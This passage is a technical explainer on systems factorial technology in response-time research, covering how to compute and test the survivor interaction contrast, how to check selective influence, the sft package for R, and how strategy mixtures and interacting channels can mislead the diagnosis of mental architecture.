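Averaging across people removes random variation, and it is harmless if everyone does the task in the same way. Fific gives the example of a group in which everyone searches memory serially, but at different rates. Each person's response times form a straight line, and so does the average, whose slope is the mean of the individual slopes. He contrasts this with a group in which half the people do long multiplication and half multiply by drawing lines, so that their average time describes a method nobody uses.

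As with the single-trial curves, averaging people's SICs is safe when the curves share a sign or a balance of areas. The average can mislead when people differ in architecture or stopping rule. Suppose two people both process the lights in parallel. One follows the OR rule, with the channel speeds of the worked example. The other is twice as fast and follows the AND rule. The table gives their curves, their average, and the average if they swapped stopping rules but kept their speeds.

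| Curve | SIC at 100 ms | SIC at 250 ms | SIC at 500 ms | SIC at 1,000 ms | MIC (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow person, parallel OR | +0.022 | +0.057 | +0.054 | +0.014 | +41.7 |
| Fast person, parallel AND | −0.049 | −0.054 | −0.014 | −0.000 | −20.8 |
| Average of these two | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.020 | +0.007 | +10.4 |
| Average with the rules swapped | +0.013 | −0.001 | −0.020 | −0.007 | −10.4 |

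The first average is negative until about 241 milliseconds and positive afterwards, with a negative area of about 2 milliseconds and a positive area of about 12. This is the coactive pattern, although neither person pools evidence. With the rules swapped, the average is positive first and then negative, which fits none of the five arrangements. If the two people were equally fast, their curves would cancel at every moment and the average would look like serial OR processing. Pooling their trials into one data set gives the same result as averaging their curves if each person contributes equally to every condition, because the pooled survivor functions are then the averages of theirs.

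Fific used data from a search task to test the effects of averaging and of collapsing the factorial design. Each made the diagnosis of the underlying processes less accurate, as did the two combined. He accepts that analysing group data is sometimes justified, for example when each person has provided too little data to analyse separately.

Fox and Houpt took a middle course, using a statistical model that estimates the MIC for the group and for each participant at the same time. The group estimate is easier to trust when the individual estimates agree with it. Analyzing participants separately still assumes that each person uses one strategy throughout the task. Someone who switches strategies between trials can produce the same misleading averages on their own.

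## Checking that each factor affects only one process

Careful design makes selective influence more likely but does not guarantee it. For independent channels, selective influence means that the distribution of the left channel's time, X, depends only on the left light, and the distribution of the right channel's time, Y, depends only on the right light.

Without selective influence, any architecture can produce any set of response times. Suppose T is the response time on any one trial in any of the four conditions. A serial AND model reproduces the data exactly if each channel takes T/2. A parallel AND model does so if the left channel takes T and the right takes T/2, and a parallel OR model does so if the left takes T and the right takes 2T. All three models fit any SIC, so the SIC alone gives no information about architecture. Selective influence rules these models out because in each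 of them the time of both channels depends on the brightness of both lights.

### Direct and indirect failures

Selective influence fails directly when a factor acts on both channels. For example, glare from a bright left light might make the right light harder to see.

Selective influence fails indirectly when a factor changes how long one channel takes, and that time affects how long the other channel takes. Suppose a person checks the left light and then the right, and a slow first check makes their attention flag, so the right channel takes 20 per cent longer whenever the left one takes more than 230 milliseconds. As in the earlier single-trial example, the left channel takes 200 milliseconds with a bright light and 260 with a dim one, and the right channel would normally take 230 or 330. The response times are 430 milliseconds for HH, 536 for LH, 530 for HL and 656 for LL. The MIC is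 +20 instead of zero. The SIC is −1 for 100 milliseconds and later +1 for 120, which is the coactive pattern, even though the person checked the lights one at a time.

The parallel system with shared capacity, described earlier, also fails indirectly. An experimenter can often remove a direct failure by changing the display, but an indirect failure may persist in any display because it comes from how the person processes the lights. Townsend and Thomas (1994), in *Stochastic dependencies in parallel and serial models*, examined how dependence between channels affects the interactions that factorial experiments measure.

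### The standard check

The experimenter usually cannot time the two channels separately, so the standard check uses the overall response times. If selective influence holds and dimming a light slows its own channel, dimming can delay the response but cannot make it earlier. The survivor functions should therefore have this order at every time t:

S_LL(t) ≥ S_LH(t) ≥ S_HH(t)

S_LL(t) ≥ S_HL(t) ≥ S_HH(t)

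Either of the two mixed conditions may be the slower one. The experimenter checks the order separately for each person:

1. Plot the four survivor functions from the trials with both lights on.
2. Pair the conditions that differ in only one light: LL with LH, LL with HL, LH with HH, and HL with HH.
3. In each pair, find the largest gap by which the dimmer condition's curve lies above the brighter condition's curve, and test whether it is larger than chance would produce. All four gaps should be significant.
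4. In each pair, find the largest gap in the opposite direction and test it in the same way. None of these four should be significant.

Each test is a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap, D, between two distributions. With n trials in each condition, the probability of a gap of at least D between samples from the same distribution is approximately exp(−n·D²).

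Houpt's *Dominance Test for Selective Influence* describes a function that runs all eight tests. The function, part of the sft package for the statistical language R, reports a pass if the results match steps 3 and 4, a failure if any gap in the wrong direction is significant, and an ambiguous result otherwise.

With few trials, many results will be ambiguous. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a gap must be at least 0.17 with 100 trials per condition, or 0.087 with 400. In the worked parallel OR example, the largest true gap between HH and either mixed condition is only 0.105. With 100 trials per condition, a person who meets every assumption could easily fail to show the significant gaps needed to pass. Small samples also make it harder to detect a gap in the wrong direction, so finding none is weak evidence unless the four predicted gaps are significant too.

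A failure does not prove that selective influence is false, because the order also depends on stochastic dominance within each channel.

### How the check can miss a failure

The order can also hold when selective influence fails. Suppose a person detects two lights in parallel and responds to whichever they detect first. Each channel's detection time is exponential, usually with a rate of 2 per second for a dim light and 4 for a bright one. When both lights are bright, however, both channels have a rate of 6. The left channel's rate for a bright left light is therefore 4 when the right light is dim and 6 when it is bright, which violates selective influence.

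| Condition | Left rate | Right rate | Combined rate | Mean response time (ms) | S at 100 ms | S at 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | 2 | 4 | 250 | 0.670 | 0.135 |
| LH | 2 | 4 | 6 | 166.7 | 0.549 | 0.050 |
| HL | 4 | 2 | 6 | 166.7 | 0.549 | 0.050 |
| HH | 6 | 6 | 12 | 83.3 | 0.301 | 0.002 |

The survivor functions are in the predicted order at every time after zero, so with enough trials this person would pass all eight tests. But the MIC is 250 − 166.7 − 166.7 + 83.3, which is zero. The SIC is e^(−4t) − 2e^(−6t) + e^(−12t), with t in seconds. It is negative until about 305 milliseconds and positive afterwards, and the negative and positive areas are each about 22 milliseconds. This is the serial AND pattern, so the experimenter would infer the wrong architecture and the wrong stopping rule.

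The check misses this failure because it tests only whether brightening a light speeds up the response. The SIC also depends on how much that speedup changes when the other light is bright instead of dim.

### Channels that share a source of variation

Drowsiness that slows both channels does not violate selective influence, provided that brightness does not affect the drowsiness. Dzhafarov, Schweickert and Sung (2003), in *Mental architectures with selectively influenced but stochastically interdependent components*, analysed this kind of dependence. Their approach writes the two times as:

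X = f(left brightness, C, C_X)

Y = g(right brightness, C, C_Y)

C is a source of randomness common to both channels, such as drowsiness. C_X and C_Y are separate sources that each affect one channel. Selective influence holds if such functions exist and the lights do not change the distribution of any of the three sources. The two channels must also be independent once C is fixed.

The SIC predictions still hold because the earlier derivations apply to the trials at each fixed level of C, and averaging over the levels preserves the signs and the balance of positive and negative areas, as averaging over single-trial curves does.

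Suppose a person is alert on half the trials, with the worked example's rates of 2 and 4 per second, and drowsy on the other half, with both rates halved. At 250 milliseconds, the parallel OR SIC is +0.057 on alert trials and +0.030 on drowsy trials, so the observed SIC is their average, +0.043. The observed MIC is +62.5 milliseconds.

The averaging works only if the mixture of alert and drowsy trials is the same in all four conditions. If two bright lights always woke the person up, every HH trial would be an alert trial. The SIC would then be −0.073 at 250 milliseconds, and the MIC would be zero. The four survivor functions would still be in the predicted order, so the standard check would not reveal the problem.

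In their trial-by-trial argument, Zhang and Dzhafarov use an equivalent definition that combines the three sources into one, R, so that the value of R determines both channels' times.

This definition implies marginal selectivity, which means that the distribution of X does not change with the right light and the distribution of Y does not change with the left. But marginal selectivity is not sufficient for selective influence. Suppose that at either brightness each channel has a short time and a long time, and each occurs on half the trials. In the HH, HL and LH conditions, the channels' times are always both short or both long, while in the LL condition one is always short and the other long. Marginal selectivity holds because each channel's times are half short and half long at either brightness of the other light.

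No common source could produce this pattern. For a fixed R, the left channel's result with a bright light must match both the right channel's result with a bright light and its result with a dim light. The left channel's result with a dim light must also match the right channel's result with a bright light. All four results are therefore the same, so the two channels cannot give opposite results in the LL condition.

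Zhang and Dzhafarov give a test that detects such cases from the correlation ρ between X and Y in each condition. Selective influence requires:

|ρ_HH·ρ_HL − ρ_LH·ρ_LL| ≤ √(1 − ρ_HH²)·√(1 − ρ_HL²) + √(1 − ρ_LH²)·√(1 − ρ_LL²)

In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. The same inequality appears in quantum mechanics, where physicists use related conditions to test whether hidden variables could explain a set of measurements.

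### Testing selective influence with a trackball

These tests need a measurement from each channel, and most response-time tasks provide only the total time. In *Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks*, Zhang, Yang and Kujala (2018) designed two tasks in which each channel produces a visible result. Participants rolled a trackball until an adjustable figure matched a fixed one, then clicked. In one task the figure was a dot in a circle, and they matched its horizontal and vertical coordinates. In the other it was a flower-like outline whose shape depended on two numbers called amplitudes.

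Twenty-one students in the United States and Taiwan took part. Three of them did both tasks, giving 24 data sets. Each person completed between 800 and 1,890 trials per task, without time pressure.

Both features had to match, which ruled out the OR arrangements. In most versions, the computer recorded the adjustments every 10 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues show typical trials in which the two features changed at the same time, and they took this to rule out serial AND processing. The correct diagnosis should therefore have been either parallel AND or coactive processing.

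Zhang and colleagues tested selective influence on the final settings rather than on the channels' times. They divided each feature of the fixed figure into two ranges, such as coordinates below 50 pixels and those of 50 or more. They first tested marginal selectivity, for example by checking whether the distribution of horizontal settings changed with the target's vertical coordinate.

Data sets that passed then went through the linear feasibility test. Each setting was also divided into two categories. On any trial, a person has four potential results: the horizontal setting they would make for each range of the horizontal target, and the vertical setting they would make for each range of the vertical target. Because each result falls into one of two categories, there are 16 possible combinations. The test searches for 16 non-negative probabilities that add up to one and reproduce the observed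 proportions in all four conditions. If such probabilities exist, a common source could have produced the settings.

| Task | Selective influence on settings | Data sets | Kept the response-time order | Diagnosis from SIC and MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Passed | 5 | 5 | 2 parallel AND, 3 inconclusive |
| Dot | Failed | 8 | 8 | 1 parallel AND, 1 parallel OR, 6 inconclusive |
| Shape | Passed | 6 | 6 | 4 parallel AND, 1 coactive, 1 inconclusive |
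| Shape | Failed | 5 | 1 | 1 parallel AND |

All the data sets that passed on marginal selectivity also passed the linear feasibility test, so the simpler test accounted for every failure.

The parallel OR result is the study's main evidence that the standard check is not enough. The participant's response times were in the predicted order, but the SIC and MIC indicated an arrangement that the task did not allow. Zhang and colleagues used a lenient significance level of 0.33 for the SIC and MIC because a stricter one makes a flat, serial OR result more likely. The lenient level does not explain the parallel OR result, which would also have been significant at 0.05. But this is only one case, and if one of the 13 dot data sets had gone wrong at random, it would have had an 8 in 13 chance of being among those that failed on the settings.

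The shape task gives stronger evidence that the test on settings is informative. The order of response times broke down in four of the five data sets that failed the test and in none of the six that passed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. The order was borderline in one of the six that passed, and counting it as a breakdown raises the figure to about 7 per cent.

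Zhang and colleagues' check on the response times was also more lenient than Houpt's. They required only that there be no significant gap in the wrong direction. None of the 13 dot data sets showed all four predicted gaps at the significance level they used, so none would have passed under Houpt's rule.

The main limitation is that the study tested where people left the trackball, not how long each channel took. Someone might set the horizontal coordinate equally accurately for every vertical target but take longer to do so when the vertical target is far away. That person would pass the test on settings while violating selective influence on times. Zhang and colleagues present the link between settings and times as speculation. They could not measure the channels' times directly because people often adjusted both features together, then one alone for a while, so neither channel had a clear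 finishing time.

### What to do when the check fails

If the result is ambiguous, the experimenter can collect more trials or increase the difference in brightness between the bright and dim lights. If the survivor functions differ significantly in the wrong direction, the experimenter should not infer an architecture from that person's SIC, and should look at where the functions cross. A crossing among the fastest responses may come from guessing, which the no-light trials can help confirm. A crossing among the slowest may mean the person sometimes missed a dim light or lost concentration.

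If the supposedly faster level of a factor is slower at every level of the other factor, the experimenter may have the High and Low labels the wrong way round. In the version of the dot task that mixed in trials with only one coordinate to adjust, all five participants were slower when the target was far from the centre. In the versions without those trials, seven of eight were slower when it was near. Pilot sessions should therefore use the same mixture of trials as the main experiment.

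The experimenter should decide which level of each factor is High and which is Low before calculating the SIC. Swapping the labels on one factor reverses the sign of the whole curve, so a parallel AND result would look like parallel OR. Swapping the labels on both factors leaves the curve unchanged.

If a factor speeds responses at one level of the second factor but slows them at another, relabelling the levels cannot help. Two participants in the shape task responded more slowly when one amplitude was positive and the other negative than when both had the same sign. Their speed depended on the relation between the two features, so an experimenter would need to choose different features. If the stimuli are lights and the cause is glare, moving them further apart may be enough.

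If the channels themselves interact, changing the display may not be enough. The experimenter can instead compare the data with models of interacting channels. Houpt notes that Eidels and colleagues have worked out SIC predictions for such models.

Leaving out people who fail the check can also bias the results, because they may process the task differently from those who pass. The experimenter should set the exclusion rule in advance and report how many people it removes. In the dot task, excluding everyone who failed on the settings would leave 5 of 13 participants, only 2 of whom had a clear diagnosis.

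## Computing the contrast and testing it

Even if a person's true SIC is zero at every time point, the estimated curve will vary above and below zero because each survivor function is estimated from a limited number of trials. The experimenter therefore needs to test whether departures from zero are real or due to sampling error. The procedure here applies to one person at a time, after that person's data have passed the check on the order of the survivor functions.

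### From raw trials to a curve

The experimenter first removes practice trials, wrong responses, and responses too early to be reactions to the lights. Glavan and Houpt, in *Highly Facilitatory Parallel Processing During Visual Search*, dropped each participant's first session. The experimenter should fix any time limits in advance and use the same ones in all four conditions. Upper limits are risky because they can remove the late positive part of the serial AND curve.

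In each condition, the estimate of S(t) is the proportion of trials with response times longer than t. This needs no smoothing or grouping into time bins. With n trials in a condition, the estimate falls by 1/n at each response, so each LL or HH response lowers the SIC by 1/n and each LH or HL response raises it by 1/n. The SIC starts and ends at zero.

An example with only four trials per condition shows the steps:

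| Condition | Response times (ms) | Mean (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 210, 240, 260, 300 | 252.5 |
| LH | 230, 270, 310, 350 | 290 |
| HL | 220, 280, 305, 355 | 290 |
| LL | 290, 330, 380, 420 | 355 |

The curve drops to −0.25 at 210 milliseconds, returns to zero at 220, rises to +0.25 at 230, and so on. The height of its highest point, called D+, is 0.5, reached between 355 and 380 milliseconds. The depth of its lowest point, called D−, is 0.25. The MIC is 355 − 290 − 290 + 252.5 = 27.5 milliseconds, which equals the net area under the curve.

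### Testing D+ and D−

Houpt and Townsend (2010) developed the first statistical test for the SIC in *The Statistical Properties of the Survivor Interaction Contrast* and checked it on simulated data. We can derive the formula for the test's p-values by counting steps.

If brightness has no effect, all four conditions have the same distribution. The responses then arrive in random order, and the curve is a random sequence of 2n steps up and 2n steps down. The p-value for D+ is the proportion of such sequences that climb at least as high as the observed curve, whose maximum height in steps is k = n·D+.

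To count these sequences, take one that reaches height k and reverse every step after it first gets there. The original sequence ended at zero, so the altered one ends at 2k. Every sequence that ends at 2k must pass through k on the way, so the two sets match one to one. A sequence ending at 2k has 2n + k steps up. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the p-value is:

p = C(4n, 2n + k) / C(4n, 2n)

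In the small example, n is 4 and k is 2, so p = 8,008/12,870 = 0.62. As n grows, the ratio approaches exp(−n·D²/2). The general formula, which also allows unequal numbers of trials, is:

p = exp(−2·N·D²), where N = 1/(1/n_LL + 1/n_LH + 1/n_HL + 1/n_HH)

With n trials in every condition, N is n/4 and the two expressions agree. The formula gives 0.61 for the small example, close to the exact value. It also applies to D−. *Bayesian Analyses of the Survivor Interaction Contrast* (Houpt, Heathcote and colleagues, 2012) gives the same tail formula for large samples, and the significance levels it reports for nine participants are consistent with the formula. For example, the paper marks √N·D+ = 1.44 as significant (the formula gives p = 0.016) and 1.11 as non-significant (p = 0.085).

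If the true SIC is flat but the four distributions differ, as in serial OR processing, the estimated curve varies less than this derivation assumes, so the formula's p-values tend to be too large. Testing D+ and D− at 5 per cent each gives at most about a 10 per cent chance that either is significant when the true curve is flat.

Some researchers have instead used bootstrapping, resampling the data many times to get a confidence interval for the SIC at each time point. Houpt, Blaha and colleagues (2013), in *Systems factorial technology with R*, note that checking every interval against zero gives far too many false positives. Correcting for the number of intervals as if they were independent makes a significant result almost impossible. The D+ and D− test avoids both problems by testing the curve as a whole.

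### Testing the MIC

*Functions for Systems Factorial Technology Analysis of Data* (Houpt and Blaha, 2025) includes two versions of the MIC test. One is an ordinary analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the MIC with the variation in response times within each condition.

The other is the adjusted rank transform. It takes each response time and subtracts the mean for that trial's level of the left light and the mean for its level of the right light. It then ranks the results across all four conditions and runs an ANOVA on the ranks. Ranking limits the influence of a few very slow responses, but it also changes the hypothesis slightly. Skewed distributions can have equal means and different average ranks, so the ranks can show an interaction even when the true MIC is zero. If the two versions disagree, the experimenter should look for outliers or large differences in spread between conditions.

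### From three results to a verdict

The table lists the conclusion for each combination of results. The first five rows follow the decision rule of Houpt and colleagues, and the other rows cover combinations that match none of the five models.

| D+ significant | D− significant | MIC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not significant | Serial OR, or too little data |
| Yes | Yes | Not significant | Serial AND |
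| Yes | No | Significantly positive | Parallel OR |
| No | Yes | Significantly negative | Parallel AND |
| Yes | Yes | Significantly positive | Coactive |
| Yes | No | Not significant | Unclear; probably parallel OR or coactive |
| No | Yes | Not significant | Unclear; parallel AND or serial AND |
| No | No | Significant | Unclear; positive suggests parallel OR or coactive, negative suggests parallel AND |
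| Any other combination | | | None of the five; check selective influence and changes of strategy |

The test results do not depend on the order of the excursions. A curve that rises first and then falls could match the serial AND row, although a true serial AND curve always starts negative. The experimenter should therefore plot the curve as well as test it.

Serial OR is the weakest conclusion in the table because it rests on three failures to find an effect. A flat curve can also occur if the person processes the lights in parallel but did too few trials, or if dimming barely slowed the channels. Suppose a person follows the parallel OR model of the worked example and does 100 trials per condition. The observed SIC would have to reach 0.245 to be significant, almost four times its true peak, and the ANOVA would detect the MIC only about 21 per cent of the time, so most such people would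 appear to be serial OR processors.

To make a flat result more convincing, the experimenter can estimate from the single-light trials how much dimming slows each channel, then multiply the two effects to predict the parallel OR curve. If the experiment had enough trials to detect a curve of that height, a flat result is evidence against parallel OR. This prediction assumes that each channel runs at the same speed whether or not the other light is on.

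### How many trials the tests need

The exponential channels of the worked example run twice as fast with a bright light as with a dim one, and the parallel OR curve peaks at 0.0625. The peak is the same for any pair of rates in that ratio. Setting p to 0.05 in the formula, with n trials per condition, gives:

n = 2·ln(20)/D² = 5.99/D²

An observed peak of 0.0625 therefore becomes just significant at 1,534 trials per condition. If each light appears on two-thirds of trials, that means 13,806 trials in all, or more than 15 hours at four seconds each. Sampling error could make the observed peak lower than a true peak of 0.0625, so the person would need about 2,340 trials per condition for at least an 80 per cent chance of a significant D+.

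The MIC test is more sensitive in this case. An ANOVA would need about 300 trials per condition for the true MIC of 41.7 milliseconds to be just significant, and about 600 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 600 trials, the most likely outcome is a significant MIC without a significant D+, which is one of the unclear rows in the table. The MIC test loses this advantage under the parallel AND rule because responses are slower and more variable. The MIC then needs about 1,880 trials to be just significant, compared with 1,534 for D−.

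Serial AND processing is even harder to identify. With the same channels, its curve falls to −0.060 but later rises only to +0.024. The negative part becomes just significant at about 1,640 trials per condition, and the positive part at about 10,200. With a number of trials between these, the experimenter would probably find only the negative part, which is the pattern parallel AND processing produces.

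These numbers are unusually large because exponential times vary so much. The height of the parallel OR curve depends on the gap between each channel's survivor functions for a dim and a bright light. When times vary widely, the two distributions overlap and the gap stays small. For exponential times with a two-to-one ratio, it never exceeds 0.25. If times hardly varied, there would be a period when a channel would almost certainly have finished with a bright light and almost certainly not have finished with a dim one, so the gap would be close to 1.

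To see how much this matters, we can suppose that each channel must collect a fixed number of its own counts before it finishes, and that its rate still doubles from Low to High.

| Counts needed per channel | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Peak of parallel OR SIC | Trials per condition for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 100% | 0.063 | 1,534 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.193 | 161 |
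| 5 | 45% | 0.305 | 65 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.520 | 23 |

The last figure is rough because the formula is for large samples. Variation in the time needed to press the key would smear the curve and so raise all four numbers.

Modest samples can be enough in real experiments. Glavan and Houpt had 111 usable trials per condition in an experiment where people searched for a single feature, and all 15 participants had a significantly positive part in their SIC when the target was present. With that many trials, significance at the 5 per cent level requires an observed peak of at least 0.23.

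### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian test can support a flat curve as well as reject one, whereas the D+ and D− test can only reject it. The Bayesian test can do both because it compares how well competing models account for the data. The result is often a Bayes factor, which is how much the data change the odds between two models. Houpt and colleagues compared the D+ and D− test with two Bayesian tests in 2012. *Bayesian analyses of cognitive architecture*, a 2017 journal article by Houpt, Heathcote and Eidels, also covers the Bayesian approach.

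The parametric Bayesian test assumes that noisy evidence builds up in each channel until it reaches a threshold. It derives the response-time distributions for all five arrangements from this assumption and compares them with the data.

The nonparametric test makes no assumption about how the channels work. It gives the response times in each condition a Dirichlet process prior, which spreads probability over distributions of many shapes. It then measures how much the data raise or lower the probability of each SIC shape. Since an estimated curve is almost never exactly flat, Houpt and colleagues treated an SIC within 0.1 of zero as equivalent to zero. By that standard, the parallel OR curve that peaks at 0.0625 would count as serial OR no matter how many trials the person did.

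Houpt and colleagues simulated channels that took, on average, three times as long at Low as at High. The table shows how often each test identified the right arrangement in this simulation, and in a second simulation that included only two of the tests.

| True arrangement | D+ and D− | Nonparametric Bayesian | Parametric Bayesian | D+ and D−, second simulation | Nonparametric Bayesian, second simulation |
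|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial OR | 96% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Serial AND | 80% | 79% | 99% | 41% | 77% |
| Parallel OR | 100% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 79% |
| Parallel AND | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Coactive | 98% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The D+ and D− test made most of its errors by missing the smaller of two excursions. In the second simulation, it classified 56 per cent of serial AND data sets as parallel AND, and half of the coactive ones as parallel OR. Its parallel results are therefore less reliable than one would expect from its perfect scores on parallel data. The nonparametric test was better at finding the smaller excursion but sometimes found one that was not there, classifying 21 per cent of parallel OR data sets as coactive.

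The simulated channels followed the model that the parametric test assumes, so its high scores are less impressive than they look. Its conclusions differed from those of the other two tests on data from nine people who did both an OR and an AND task. The model also had no term for base time, the part of a response time that belongs to neither channel, and Houpt and colleagues planned to add one.

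The other two tests mostly agreed on these nine people. In the AND task, both indicated parallel AND for everyone. In the OR task, D+ was significant for eight people, while the nonparametric test favoured parallel OR for seven and serial OR for two. One person had a significant D+ (p = 0.016), but the Bayesian test favoured serial OR over parallel OR by about ten to one. Both results can be right because a curve can be reliably above zero and still close enough to zero to count as flat.

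Many experiments have few trials per person, and Houpt and Fifić's hierarchical model addresses this problem. Like the model that Fox and Houpt used, it estimates group and individual MICs together. It treats each person's MIC as a draw from a common distribution, so a noisy individual estimate moves towards the group mean. Suppose the group's MICs average 40 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20, and one person's observed MIC is −10 with a standard error of 37. With normal distributions, that person's revised estimate is about 28. This adjustment reduces error if people do the task in the same way, but it could hide someone who uses a different arrangement. The model also cannot distinguish all five arrangements, because it uses only the MIC.

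The D+ and D− test is a reasonable default when each person completes several hundred trials per condition and the factors have strong effects. If the hypothesis is serial OR, the nonparametric Bayesian test is better, provided that the curve a parallel model would predict extends beyond the range the test treats as zero. The hierarchical model suits experiments with many participants and few trials each. The parametric test is worth using when its model, including base time, fits the response times well.

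### The sft package

The R package sft carries out most of these calculations. RDocumentation's *sft* (2025) lists 21 functions and one data set in version 2.4, which appeared in April 2025. Five of the functions concern the SIC and MIC:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `sic` | Calculates one person's SIC and runs the dominance, D+ and D−, and MIC tests |
| `sic.test` | Runs only the D+ and D− test |
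| `mic.test` | Tests the MIC by adjusted rank transform or ANOVA |
| `siDominance` | Runs only the eight dominance tests |
| `sicGroup` | Analyses every participant separately, plots the curves and names the model that fits each set of results |

The other 16 functions measure workload capacity. They include `capacity.or` and `capacity.and` for the two stopping rules, `capacityGroup` for whole experiments, `ucip.test` for significance, and `assessment` for data with errors.

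`sicGroup` takes data with one trial per row and columns for the participant, the experimental condition, whether the response was correct, the response time, and the level of each channel. The levels are coded 2 for High, 1 for Low and 0 for absent. Negative codes mark distractors, stimuli that call for the opposite response. New users can try the analysis by running `sicGroup(dots)`. The included `dots` data set has 57,600 trials from nine people who did OR and AND versions of a dot-detection task.

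The SIC functions handle only two channels, and the package does not include the Bayesian tests. The manual lists a Dirichlet process option for the dominance check as not yet implemented. The capacity function for groups excludes conditions with accuracy below 90 per cent by default, but `sicGroup` has no such setting, so the experimenter has to check accuracy separately.

The manual's page for `sic` also contains an error that could mislead someone reading a plot. It describes the serial AND and coactive curves as positive first and then negative, but they are negative first, as in the 2013 article by Houpt and colleagues.

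## When the contrast misleads

A significant D+ or D− shows that a person's SIC departs from zero, but not that one of the five arrangements produced the curve. People may switch strategies, their channels may interact, and they may respond before either channel has finished. Several of these problems leave the four survivor functions in the predicted order, so the standard check does not detect them.

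### Switching strategies from trial to trial

Suppose a person always processes the lights in parallel, but responds to the first light they detect on a share p of trials and waits for both on the rest. The SIC is then a weighted average of the two parallel curves:

SIC(t) = p·D_X(t)·D_Y(t) − (1 − p)·D_X(t)·D_Y(t) = (2p − 1)·D_X(t)·D_Y(t)

The sign of the SIC shows which stopping rule the person uses more often, but the curve is closer to zero than it would be under either rule alone. If p is 0.8, the peak in the worked example falls from 0.0625 to 0.0375, and the experimenter needs about 2.8 times as many trials to detect it. If p is 0.5, the SIC is zero at every t and the person appears to be a serial OR processor.

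More trials would not correct this mistake. At any moment t, the number of channels still running is the same whether we count them as left and right or as faster and slower. Averaging over trials, the OR and AND survivor functions therefore add up to S_X(t) + S_Y(t), and an even mixture of the two rules has the survivor function:

S(t) = ½·S_X(t) + ½·S_Y(t)

This is exactly the serial OR prediction for someone who is equally likely to check either light first. The match holds in all four conditions, so the two people have identical response-time distributions. In the worked example, the mixture's mean for HH is 250 milliseconds, halfway between 125 and 375 and equal to the serial OR value.

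To distinguish the mixture from a serial OR processor, the experimenter can try to change p. Instructions that stress speed should make the OR rule more common, and those that stress caution should favor the AND rule. The mixture's SIC would then move away from zero, while the serial OR processor's would stay flat. The experimenter can also make the task require both lights, which rules out the OR rule for anyone who answers accurately.

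A mixture of strategies can also look like pooling. Suppose a person checks the lights in series and waits for both on three-quarters of trials, but follows the parallel OR rule on the rest. With the worked example's channels, the SIC then shows the coactive pattern, with a negative area of 18 milliseconds until about 1,030 milliseconds and a positive area of 28 milliseconds afterwards.

Calculating separate SICs for early and late sessions, or for the first and second halves of each session, may reveal a change of strategy, but it will not help if the person switches at random throughout. Dividing the trials into fast and slow ones distorts both SICs, because it removes different shares of trials from the four conditions. Researchers have developed mixture analyses for SFT, including one in *Hierarchical Bayesian mixture models of processing architectures and stopping rules*.

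### Channels that speed up or slow down each other

Interaction between channels is an indirect failure of selective influence. Its effect on the SIC depends on the direction and strength of the interaction and on the stopping rule.

Suppose the task requires both lights, and the channels start in parallel with the worked example's rates. Once one channel finishes, the other runs m times as fast as before, so m above one is facilitation and m below one is inhibition. The mean response time is the mean wait for the first channel to finish plus the mean remaining wait for the second. The first wait contributes +41.7 milliseconds to the MIC, and the second contributes −83.3/m milliseconds.

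| Speed of the remaining channel | Mean for LL (ms) | MIC (ms) | Pattern of the SIC and MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 1,250 | −125 | Parallel AND |
| Unchanged | 750 | −41.7 | Parallel AND |
| Twice as fast | 500 | 0 | Serial AND |
| Three times as fast | 417 | +13.9 | Coactive |

When the remaining channel doubles its speed, as in the shared-capacity system described earlier, the system exactly matches a serial one. The survivor function for LL is (1 + 4t)e^(−4t), the same as for two dim lights checked in turn at 4 per second each.

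Under the OR rule, the response comes when the first channel finishes, so an interaction between channels affects the response time only if it happens before then. Suppose each channel needs two counts, which arrive at 4 per second for a dim light and 8 per second for a bright one. Once a channel has its first count, the other channel's counts arrive three times as fast. The SIC falls to −0.016 at about 60 milliseconds and rises to 0.10 at about 250, and the MIC is +33 milliseconds. An experimenter with enough trials would classify the processing as coactive, although the channels have separate thresholds and never pool their counts.

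The early dip occurs because two bright lights produce both first counts sooner, so the facilitation starts earlier. If the first count in one channel instead stops the other channel completely, the SIC is:

SIC(t) = e^(−4t)·(1 − e^(−4t))³

This is never negative, so the test correctly identifies parallel OR processing but gives no sign that one channel inhibits the other.

Eidels, Houpt and colleagues (2011), in *Nice Guys Finish Fast and Bad Guys Finish Last*, explored the SIC for both kinds of interaction. They used Markov models, which move between discrete states, and linear dynamic models, in which activity changes continuously. They concluded that researchers can identify the system precisely by using the SIC and workload capacity together, even though the models were fairly general.

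In the AND example, measuring capacity helps distinguish the serial system from the parallel one. Alone, each channel averages 500 milliseconds for a dim light. With two dim lights, a serial system with those channels would average 1,000 milliseconds, while the parallel system, in which one channel doubles its speed once the other finishes, averages 500. The baseline for each channel has to come from trials in which only that light matters, not from the AND task's own single-light trials.

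In the OR example, independent channels would take 313 milliseconds for LL, compared with 219 under facilitation and 375 under complete inhibition. Measuring capacity therefore detects the inhibition that the SIC does not. Capacity is less useful for distinguishing facilitation from pooling, because a coactive system with the same rates and a threshold of two counts would average 250 milliseconds, which is also faster than independent channels. Its SIC would have an early dip too.

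Distinguishing facilitation from pooling may therefore require fitting specific models to the full response-time distributions. A later paper, *Parametric supplements to systems factorial analysis*, does this using systems of accumulators, in which evidence builds up towards a threshold, to identify interacting parallel channels. Unlike the basic SIC predictions for serial and parallel systems, the result then depends on how well the chosen model describes the person.

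### Coactive processing without counts

Evidence in the Poisson model never decreases, while evidence in a Wiener process changes continuously and can fall as well as rise. The drift of a Wiener process is its average rate of increase.

Houpt and Townsend proved that the down–up–down form described earlier also holds for a system that adds two Wiener processes, one for each channel, and responds when the sum first reaches a threshold.

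The sum of two independent Wiener processes is another Wiener process, whose drift and variance are the sums of the original drifts and variances. The average time to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the drift. With a threshold of 3 and drifts of 2 per second for a dim light and 4 for a bright one, the four means and the MIC are the same as in the three-count Poisson example.

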